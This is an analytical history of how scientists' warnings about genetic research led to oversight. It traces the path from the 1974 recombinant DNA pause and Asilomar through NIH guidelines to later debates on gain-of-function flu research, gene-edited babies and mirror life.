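By then NIH had some discouraging experience with voluntary precautions. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist there, refused to share some hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the hazards and agreed to take precautions. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and by then head of Cold Spring Harbor, listed the ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. NIH eventually made recipients sign an agreement, but Fredrickson notes that a number of them failed to keep it.

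The alarm spread beyond Berg's circle in June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire. Boyer told the participants that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used EcoRI to join two plasmids and had put the result into *E. coli*. "Now we can combine any DNA," someone called out. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. Singer and Söll controlled only the programme. With half a day left, they gave the subject about half an hour. Those still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences, an independent body that advises the government, to set up a committee. They also agreed to publish the request, which *Science* printed in September.

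The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* credits this meeting with the scientists' later pause in research. But the letter was only a request for a committee, and the call for a pause came a year later.

Boyer's talk came closest to being a focusing event in the early history of recombinant DNA. It was sudden and revealed a possible future harm, but only a room of specialists heard it, so it doesn't meet the last part of Birkland's definition. Officials and the public learned of the problem from the scientists' letter. The scientists therefore had time to describe the risk in their own terms and prepare a response before anyone else took a position.

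### The 1974 pause

The Academy had prestige but no power over laboratories. At Singer's suggestion, it asked Berg to lead the study, and he chose six colleagues, including Watson and the virologist David Baltimore. They met for one day in April 1974 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, reportedly said that if they had any guts, they would tell people not to do the experiments.

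In a report released on July 18, they asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. They also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

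The request to NIH and the plan for a meeting mattered at least as much as the pause. A pause alone would have left open who could end it and on what terms. Berg's group acted as policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense by naming an agency that could act, what it should do and a date for working out the details.

The group could not compel anyone to comply, so it relied on its members' reputations and their promise to hold back their own work. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, stopped some experiments and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, complained that the statement was pompous. Britain's Medical Research Council set up a working party to decide how to respond. Because the British action grew out of the same push, it is not independent evidence that governments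 would have acted without it.

### Asilomar, February 1975

Berg's organising committee planned nearly the whole international meeting in one day in September 1974. NIH paid most of the cost. Berg drew up the final guest list of about 150 people, around 60 of them from outside the United States. Almost all were molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and officials. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

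The conference opened at Asilomar on February 24, 1975. Baltimore told the participants that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to. A panel on plasmids proposed a detailed system of restrictions, and Anderson asked its members to raise their hands if they had worked with organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, now wanted to end it without the panel's restrictions.

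Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted biological containment, which means using bacteria, viruses or plasmids so weakened that they cannot survive outside the laboratory. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night and had a safer design on paper by morning. Biological containment could supplement physical barriers such as sealed cabinets, so the participants could match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and let most of the work resume.

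The lawyers increased the pressure to agree. On the third evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, talked about negligence suits and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up in charge of the rules. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to prove they could finish what they had started. The organising committee worked through the night on a statement, and the participants went through it the next morning. When Berg called the final vote, only four or five people opposed the statement, including Cohen, who protested that he had not seen the final wording.

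Admirers of Asilomar usually describe it as an act of restraint. The participants also wanted to keep control of their own field, and they feared outside regulation most just before they agreed. Both motives were reasons to vote the same way, so the vote cannot show which mattered more.

The next day, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee held its first meeting and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. Berg's group had asked for the committee seven months earlier. Without the committee, the Asilomar statement would have been another voluntary appeal.

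### Why NIH could make the rules stick

The advisory committee, made up mostly of biomedical researchers, spent more than a year turning the Asilomar principles into guidelines. NIH released them on June 23, 1976. They banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary laboratory precautions) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and sealed cabinets). Riskier experiments also required weakened microbes.

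NIH had no general power to regulate laboratories, but it and the National Science Foundation provided most of the money for recombinant DNA research, and a scientist who ignored the guidelines could lose a grant. NIH could therefore bind most of the field without a statute. It also already had the experts and the committees that scientists were used to obeying. NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) still describes the guidelines as a "term and condition of award". According to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, an article on how research institutions share safety reviews, an institution with any federal funding for this research must now apply the guidelines to all its recombinant DNA work, even projects with no federal money.

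Fredrickson, who became NIH director in 1975, estimated in a memoir that recombinant DNA took at least half his time from 1976 to 1978. He preferred guidelines to regulations partly because NIH could revise guidelines quickly as evidence came in. He opened the committee's deliberations to the public and published its correspondence, which made it harder for critics to accuse NIH of secrecy.

Some scientists disliked the arrangement, including the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who saw a conflict of interest in NIH both funding the research and policing it. Enforcement also had gaps. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a federal bioethics commission, describes a breach at UCSF in early 1977. Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that an NIH committee had provisionally approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. When Ullrich learned of the mistake, he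 destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. His laboratory chiefs announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach.

Yi cites the UCSF case as evidence that the rules had little effect on the commercial race to clone insulin. But the case also seems to show that the rules had some force, because although they failed to prevent the violation, they made a leading laboratory throw away its bacteria and start again. NIH did punish a later offender, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. The penalties affected his existing grants and his ability to win new ones for three years.

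### Cambridge and the people next door

The NIH guidelines treated safety as a laboratory matter. Ann Arbor, home of the University of Michigan, was the first town to challenge this, and a two-day forum there in early 1976 drew more than 600 people. The university went ahead with its research. The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, became much better known.

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, and several of its biologists objected. Some belonged to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the protests against the Vietnam War. The objectors had little hope of winning inside the university, so they invited a Cambridge city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to observe a review of the project. On June 8, 1976, the *Boston Phoenix*, an alternative newspaper, ran a cover story that brought the project to the attention of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

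Vellucci knew nothing about molecular biology but had been fighting Harvard for years. He had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. *Doomsday*, a 1977 *Time* cover story, quotes him warning that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that his more lasting contribution was to help turn recombinant DNA into an issue of urban public health. He asked why anyone would do such work in one of the country's most densely populated cities and talked about sewers that overflowed into the river. This framing mattered because a city had no say over national research policy but had broad powers to remove causes of sickness.

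The council held hearings in the summer of 1976 and imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended until February 1977. The National Library of Medicine's history dates the hearings to the summer of 1977, but this must be a mistake, because *Time*'s article, a 1978 *Harvard Crimson* report and Cook-Deegan's paper all date the end of the moratorium to early 1977. Accounts also differ on whether the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work or only the higher containment levels.

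Meanwhile a citizens' review board studied the question. Its members included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a homemaker and an engineer, according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in Science for the People's magazine. The board heard 75 hours of testimony over about four months and recommended allowing the research under tighter conditions than NIH's, including health monitoring for laboratory workers. The council banned P4 experiments, required compliance with the NIH guidelines and created a city biohazards committee.

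Time called Cambridge's new standards only slightly stricter than NIH's, while Park and Thacher called them significantly stricter. The standards did constrain some researchers. Baltimore complained to the MIT provost that Cambridge prohibited some research he wanted to do that NIH allowed, and Harvard biologists had to borrow space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready.

Friends of the Earth, an environmental organisation, sued to delay recombinant DNA research until NIH had issued a full environmental impact statement, the study that federal law requires before major government actions. Fredrickson had decided to release the guidelines first because he thought it most urgent to let the research proceed. NIH published a draft statement in September 1976 and the final version in October 1977.

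### Why Congress passed no law

The National Library of Medicine counts "no fewer than twelve" bills to regulate recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. Cook-Deegan counts sixteen, two by March 1977 and fourteen over the next few years. The counts are compatible, since the first is a minimum and the second may cover a longer period. In early 1977 most people involved expected a law and were arguing only over its contents.

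Burke Zimmerman worked for the House subcommittee that handled the main bill and wrote a briefing paper on a two-year interim version of it. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* reports that the relevant subcommittees, the White House, NIH and most scientists all accepted the NIH guidelines as sound and wanted them to cover everyone. Companies were the obvious gap because they did not depend on NIH grants. The National Library of Medicine's history states that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies compelled private laboratories to comply, but this seems too strong. If it were fully true, there would have been little need for the bill. Chira's 1978 *Crimson* report, *Red Tape and DNA*, describes companies as free to do the work without restrictions.

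The main disagreement was over whether federal rules should override stricter local ones. Universities wanted a strong override because they feared a different set of rules in every town, and Harvard had just been through the moratorium in Cambridge. Environmental groups and Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, who sponsored the Senate bill, wanted to protect local powers. Under the interim House bill, a local rule could stand only if it was stricter than the federal one and necessary to protect health or the environment.

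Harvard and two other universities formed a lobby called Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a representative in Washington. Chira reports that Harley Staggers, who chaired the House committee, asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement bill after Harvard withdrew its support from the original. Congressional staff called Harvard arrogant and aggressive, which its administrators denied. Zimmerman puts more weight on procedure. In 1977, members offered so many amendments on administrative details that the bills lost momentum before reaching the floor, and many scientists mistook federal involvement for repression.

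The administration also had a way to act without Congress under section 361 of a public health law, which lets the health secretary issue rules to control communicable diseases. Kennedy and another senator asked the secretary to consider using it, but government lawyers advised that this might exceed the secretary's authority. Zimmerman thought it would work legally but that many people feared it would set a precedent for extending the law to other activities.

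As the bills stalled, scientists became less afraid. Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in most experiments, was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ. Many scientists told public hearings that they had exaggerated the danger. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, objected that NIH was weakening the guidelines without scientific criteria. A lobbyist for Friends of the Earth suspected that NIH wanted to soften the rules before Congress could write them into law. An NIH spokesman replied that the agency had been discussing the changes since before the current bill existed.

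The most plausible explanation combines these reasons. The fight over the override took up the period when concern was highest, and each month of delay made a law seem less necessary because the guidelines were already working. Congress passed no law even though Kingdon's three streams had met in 1977, so studies of successful policies leave out cases like this one.

The oil spill bill had stalled over the same question until the Exxon Valdez ran aground, but no accident broke the deadlock over recombinant DNA. Two cases are not proof, but they suggest that a legislature may need a sudden event more than an agency does, because an agency can act without settling every dispute among its critics.

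### Relaxation and the advisory committee's later history

NIH revised the guidelines in late 1978, and the changes took effect in January 1979. They eased the containment rules for work with *E. coli* and made researchers' own institutions more responsible for interpreting and enforcing the guidelines. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, had required NIH to add members from outside science to the advisory committee. Fredrickson worried that the outside members would not understand the technical issues, but he later thought they had helped to calm the politics. The committee's new chairman, Ray Thornton, was a former congressman.

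In 1980 and 1981 the committee considered proposals to abolish itself and make the remaining guidelines voluntary. Some of the organisers of Asilomar supported the idea. Fredrickson and Thornton loosened the rules further but kept the committee, partly to reassure the public. According to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a history of how NIH has reviewed genetic changes in people, the committee's original work was winding down by 1982. It then began reviewing experiments that put DNA into human patients.

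That job shrank too. The FDA had built up its own expertise in gene therapy, and in 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, tried to abolish the committee. Scientists and others objected, and the committee survived. A patient's death in a gene therapy trial in 1999 brought more scrutiny. In 2016 NIH limited the committee to unusual proposals, and only 1% qualified for review under the new criteria. In 2019 NIH ended these reviews and renamed the body the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC), which only gives advice.

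NExTRAC's status is unclear. NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page shows a new two-year charter filed in September 2025, but a press report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society says NIH had told members it was closing the committee. In August 2026 NIH also proposed replacing the guidelines with a broader policy on biological hazards, and it took comments until October 19.

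About 90 communities in the Boston area had their own local rules by 2024, long after most biologists had stopped worrying. Scheffler traces many of these rules to companies that wanted stability. When the biotechnology firm Biogen was looking for a site in 1980, an executive preferred Cambridge to neighbouring towns because the fight there was already over. The city had accidentally repealed its own rules in 1978, and Biogen helped to revive and revise them. Vellucci voted against the new ordinance in 1981 but soon came to value the industry's jobs and taxes. The head of another biotechnology firm said that in 1982 Vellucci privately promised to "roast" the company in public and told its chief executive not to worry.

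### Who asked the question

On the third day at Asilomar, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, which argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the technology alone and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Historians have since made similar criticisms. Yi summarises the charge that the organisers reduced a broad question about genetic engineering to a technical one about laboratory safety, and left out people the technology might affect.

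The Asilomar organisers left out the prospect of altering human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a 2025 comparison of the debates in Germany and the United States, points out that press coverage at the time linked gene splicing to that prospect. The organisers also avoided the question of who would profit, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Berg knew about it.

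An earlier warning shows what the narrow frame achieved. In 1969 James Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith isolated a single bacterial gene at Harvard and used the occasion to warn that people might one day misuse genetic manipulation on human beings. The press covered the warning, and it influenced younger scientists, including Mertz. But Shapiro and Beckwith called for public awareness and proposed no measure that an agency could adopt. Berg's group asked NIH to specify how laboratories should handle bacteria, which it had the power to do. No agency had comparable power over the future of human heredity. Leaving out the wider questions probably helped Asilomar produce rules quickly, but it also gave critics good reason to take their case to city councils and the courts.

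Defenders say the critics overlook the main achievement, which is that scientists warned the public before any harm had occurred. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, makes this case in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He concedes that the guest list was narrow and the meeting partly private, but treats these as details of an 18-month process. He argues that nobody in 1975 could estimate the risk with confidence, and that the caution delayed research by two or three years at most.

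Walters gives a good answer to people who think the biologists overreacted, but a weaker one to those who objected to being left out. NIH later added lay members to the committee, and Fredrickson came to see this as an improvement, which suggests that the objection had merit. But a broader group would not necessarily have asked broader questions. The Cambridge review board, which included no one with a professional interest in the research, decided that the philosophical issues raised by genetic engineering were outside its remit.

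American policy later encouraged genetically modified crops but was cautious about stem cells and cloning. Sheingate (2006), in *Promotion Versus Precaution*, analysed congressional hearings on biotechnology to explain the difference. The kinds of committee that held hearings, their attention to risks and benefits, and the interest groups involved all varied with the application. The underlying science overlapped a great deal, so the danger of genetic engineering in general cannot explain the split. Sheingate argues that institutions reinforce earlier policy choices, and that this also helps to explain why the United States and Europe diverged.

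Hearing records cannot fully show how much a committee shapes its members' views of an issue and how much legislators seek out committees that suit views they already hold. Recombinant DNA research does fit Sheingate's argument in one respect. NIH took charge of laboratory safety in 1975, when companies had barely entered the field, and it was still writing the rules in 2026.

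## Later warnings in genetics: virus experiments, gene editing and mirror life

The recombinant DNA case shows that a warning from scientists can lead to binding rules without an accident, but one case can't show how often that happens. Biologists have since issued similar warnings about altered bird flu viruses, heritable gene editing and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They took these warnings to many of the same institutions, and Paul Berg and David Baltimore signed one of them. The later episodes also involved things that were absent in the 1970s, such as laboratory accidents and a scientist who ignored the warnings, so comparing the cases makes it easier to tell what a warning achieves on its own.

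### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu seldom infects people and does not spread easily between them, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted papers on versions of the virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. NIH had helped fund both projects. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger property. Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that their work would help health agencies recognise a dangerous strain in nature. Critics feared that an accident, or someone copying the work to cause harm, would start a pandemic.

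In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the methods. The board had no power over the journals, but they agreed to wait. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to about a year. A meeting convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) favoured publishing in full. The board changed its mind in March after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers were out by June.

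This pause resembled the one of 1974 but served a different purpose. The flu researchers already had their results and stopped partly to gain time to explain the benefits of their work. They proposed no rules of their own.

The government nevertheless told federal agencies in March 2012, about three months after the board's recommendation, to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2013 the health department added a special review for H5N1 proposals. The warning had drawn institutional attention quickly and without an accident, but the research could continue under the reviews.

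### Accidents, a funding pause and a pandemic

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out anthrax bacteria that staff wrongly believed were dead, possibly exposing dozens of colleagues. In July a government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room on NIH's main campus. The CDC then admitted it had accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it to another federal laboratory, though nobody fell ill in any of the three incidents.

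That month a group of scientists including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch cited the accidents and called on researchers to curtail experiments that could create a pandemic virus. Other virologists organised to defend the work. On October 17 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, and mentioned the accidents in its announcement.

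The accidents explain when the pause came better than they explain why it targeted gain-of-function research, since none of the three came from a gain-of-function experiment. Mislabelled anthrax and forgotten vials are reasons to inspect storerooms and retrain staff. Officials connected the accidents to flu research because the 2011 dispute had already made it controversial and because Lipsitch's group was pressing the connection. Kingdon thought most events work this way. Nobody can know what the White House would have done without the accidents, but the warning had been public for almost three years and had led to reviews but no halt.

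NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals one by one. Fear of a pandemic from a laboratory accident was mainstream until arguments over the origins of COVID-19 polarised the subject, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), NIH then withdrew its instructions on the 2024 policy, and as of May 9 no other agency had told its grant holders how to proceed.

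The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), but they took more than 14 months. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), prohibits federal funding for research that could make a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways, if the consequences for society could be serious. A single independent panel must review borderline proposals. Scientists whose work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop and notify their funder within 24 hours, and violators can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and agencies have until mid-January 2027 to implement it.

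It also shares a weakness with the 1976 NIH guidelines. Institutions that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow it, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would require a statute.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Infectious disease experts interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens* (2026) object that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak.

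The Standard's *US curbs virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* (2026) reports the administration's claim that a leak from this kind of research in China caused COVID-19. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about that. The pandemic may have led to the ban, but the ban came more than five years later and only after a change of government. An event with a disputed cause may affect policy only when politicians who have settled on one explanation take office.

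### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so that a child born from it can pass the change on. CRISPR, a cheap and accurate tool for cutting DNA that biologists developed in 2012, made this a practical possibility. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore published a letter in *Science* that discouraged any attempt at heritable editing.

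That October the bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, also warned that heritable changes would endanger human dignity and "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015). In December an international summit in Washington said it would be "irresponsible" to make such changes until scientists knew more about the risks (Duhaime-Ross, 2015, *Scientists shouldn't edit the human gene pool, expert panel decides*).

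Unlike in the 1970s, some laws were already in place. The *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, written by critics of the practice, cites existing national prohibitions, including those of 29 countries that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding European treaty from 1997. In December 2015 the US Congress added a clause to a spending law that barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of heritably modified embryos, and has renewed it repeatedly. China had only ministry guidelines against heritable editing, with no criminal penalty.

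In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. The news broke just before the second international summit on human genome editing, in Hong Kong, where he defended the work. His announcement fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than any other event in genetics. It was sudden and the first of its kind, the people who might be harmed were two identifiable children, and regulators appear to have learned of it when the public did, although a few foreign scientists had known of his plans.

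Years of expert statements had not stopped He Jiankui. Berg's 1974 pause held because few laboratories could do the experiments and their members cared what the others thought. Chinese investigators concluded that He Jiankui had raised his own money and deliberately avoided oversight, so neither funding conditions nor foreign colleagues' disapproval would have stopped him.

The strongest response came from China. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and from March 2021 the criminal code made it an offence to implant an edited human embryo. Elsewhere the event led mostly to committees and calls for restraint. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a pause. *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019) reports that they wanted governments to declare publicly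 that they would not allow clinical use for around five years. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, strongly backed the idea, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* describes a divided field. The American academies, which had helped to organise the Hong Kong summit, replied in the National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* (2019). They did not adopt the moratorium but helped to set up an international commission.

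WHO appointed an expert committee within weeks of He's announcement. In July 2019 its director-general asked regulators in all countries not to allow further clinical work of this kind until they had properly considered the implications. The committee's reports in 2021 recommended a research registry and a way for people to report unsafe or illegal work. Most of the recommendations concern oversight, so BioEdge's *WHO gives in-principle endorsement to human genome editing* goes too far in describing them as effectively an endorsement of heritable editing. However, WHO did not propose a permanent ban, and it has no power to enforce its position on heritable editing.

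No international moratorium followed, but calls for one have continued. In May 2025 three organisations of gene therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They repeated the call in November, after reports that companies were trying to normalise heritable editing (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025). In June 2026, following new embryo research at Columbia University, the biologist Knoepfler asked for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026). In August Smith and Hunt added, in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (2026), that there was little medical need for embryo editing.

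### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) puts the ability to do so at least a decade away. WHO's worry is that immune systems, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, evolved to recognise ordinary bacteria and might not stop a mirror one. This worry does not extend to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce, which already exist and have promising uses as drugs.

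Scientists first warned about mirror organisms in 1992, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). WHO notes that for decades scientists discussed the risk only informally and nobody assessed it thoroughly. Funders were more interested in the possibilities. In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days to suggest bold projects for the National Science Foundation, and *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that they chose mirror bacteria as a leading candidate. That year the foundation awarded a $3 million grant to design and build mirror cells.

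Also in 2019, Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, began funding the biologist Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity work. Ornes, who wrote the article, traces the interest in mirror life to a suggestion from within Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group.

In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science* with a detailed technical report. They argued that mirror organisms "should not be created", even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling new evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. The signatories included recipients of the 2019 grant. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* names the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay among those who had once hoped to help create mirror life and changed their minds. People who give up their own project are more persuasive than outside critics, and Berg had gained credibility the same way.

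Some biologists think the warning is overdone. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin argues that a mirror bacterium would compete poorly and probably not survive well. He also doubts that it is useful to raise an alarm so long before the technology exists. John Glass, who signed the warning, replies that none of the signatories could think of a countermeasure good enough to protect the natural world. Settling the dispute by experiment would require building the organism.

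International bodies responded with advice. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board issued a brief on the subject. According to a summary by UNU, the UN university that hosts the board, the brief judged the risk from mirror molecules low and the risk from self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high. WHO published its position in February 2026. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, now lists work towards mirror organisms as an example in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*. Applicants must identify and manage the risk, but UKRI does not rule such projects out. The UK Government's 2026 progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy*, treats mirror biology as a longer-term matter to watch.

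The United States went further. A footnote in its July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research counts the creation of mirror organisms as a way of making a biological agent more harmful, so no federal agency may now fund it. The footnote came 19 months after the *Science* article, compared with the 23 months NIH took to issue its guidelines after Berg's group called for a pause.

No accident preceded the footnote, but the warning was not the only reason for it. The administration was already writing a ban on other research for reasons connected with COVID-19, and mirror life was easy to add. Ireland knows of no research group trying to make a mirror organism, so nobody lost funding because of the ban. It would have been harder to adopt in 2019, when the government was paying for the work.

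The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an organisation that grew out of the group of scientists who raised the alarm, also asked the US National Academies for the workshop recorded in their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Participants in a Geneva debate, described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), discussed who funds the research and who funds the warnings. Public agencies in the United States, China and Europe had supported the early science, while philanthropies linked to longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, have been associated with the recent warnings. A small circle of donors therefore helped to decide which risk scientists examined, though this does not make the warnings wrong.

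Governments that waited for a focusing event would act too late to prevent mirror life. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that there would be few reliable early signs and that the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. They recommend that the United States commit to never building mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying, and work first with China on shared restraint. The footnote makes the first commitment only for federally funded research. A separate RAND study in August, quoted in Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026), found that institutions recognised the problem but were making no concerted effort to govern it.

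### Synthetic biology without headlines

Synthetic biology is the attempt to design living things, or parts of them, the way engineers design machines. It covers much of the work behind mirror life and raises similar fears, yet the press paid it little attention. Between January 2005 and July 2015, the *New York Times* published 32 articles on the subject, not counting passing mentions and repeats. It published none in 2009, nine in 2010, and between one and four in most other years. Of the 32 articles, 28 mentioned a possible problem, most often bioterrorism, but usually briefly and vaguely. In some surveys, more than 80% of people had never heard of the field.

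These counts come from one newspaper and one search term. Even so, institutions clearly did not wait for press coverage. The National Science Foundation gave more than $37 million to a research centre founded in 2006 that made ethics one of its four main areas. In May 2010 the biologist Craig Venter announced a bacterium with a laboratory-made genome, and President Obama asked his new bioethics commission to study the field. The commission's report that December recommended continued vigilance rather than a moratorium.

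Venter's announcement may explain both the commission's study and the small peak in news coverage, but the ethics programme was already four years old by then. Scientists and funders had expected public concern because of earlier fights over genetic engineering and had prepared for it, but there was little controversy.

At the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, countries and campaigners could oppose the release of engineered organisms into the wild. IPS's *U.N. Body Urges Caution on Synthetic Bacteria, Geoengineering* (2010) reports that the Philippines wanted no field releases until there had been an open scientific assessment. ETC Group, which had campaigned against nanoparticles, described the advice of the convention's scientific body as a "de facto moratorium", although some governments disputed the wording. *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic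 Biology* (Saez, 2018) reports that the members adopted a decision calling for precaution in the same week as He's announcement. Campaigners had asked for a moratorium on gene drives, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a whole wild population, and they welcomed the decision, although it has no penalties and so counts as talk.

### Asilomar, fifty years later

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference and consider what biotechnology needed now. Cernea Clark (2025), in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, reports that the organisers deliberately corrected the narrow guest list of 1975 by inviting social scientists, artists, regulators and 60 younger researchers. The programme included biological weapons, which the original meeting had left out, as well as AI, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms.

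The meeting closed without a joint statement. Participants spent the next three months drafting "entreaties". Of these, 27 won the required support from at least a tenth of those present, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. One condemned biological weapons, and another suggested limiting AI developers' access to biological training data according to the data's risk.

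The wider guest list answered a fair criticism, but it probably made it harder to agree on a single proposal. In 1975 NIH had been waiting for a proposal, but this time no institution was, and the federal government was cutting research budgets. Jonathan Silberg, a Rice bioscientist who attended, called the meeting "the first leg of a relay race".

### Comparing the episodes

| Episode | Main warning | Sudden event | Where institutions acted | Speed | Highest level of attention |
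|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu research | December 2011: US advisory board asks journals to withhold methods | Laboratory accidents, 2014; COVID-19, if a laboratory caused it | White House, health department, NIH | Reviews after 3 months; funding pause after almost 3 years; funding ban after more than 14 | Binding rules |
| Heritable gene editing | 2015: scientists' letter, UNESCO committee, Washington summit | He Jiankui's announcement, November 2018 | US Congress, WHO, China's legislature | US budget clause within a year; Chinese criminal law about two years after He's announcement | Binding rules in many countries, some older than CRISPR |
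| Mirror life | December 2024: article in *Science* | None | US funding agencies; advice from WHO and a UN board | 19 months to a US funding ban | Binding rule, for US federal money only |
| Synthetic biology | No single prominent warning | Venter's bacterium, May 2010, a demonstration that harmed nobody | National Science Foundation, presidential commission, UN biodiversity convention | Ethics programme from the start; commission report in 7 months | Organisation |

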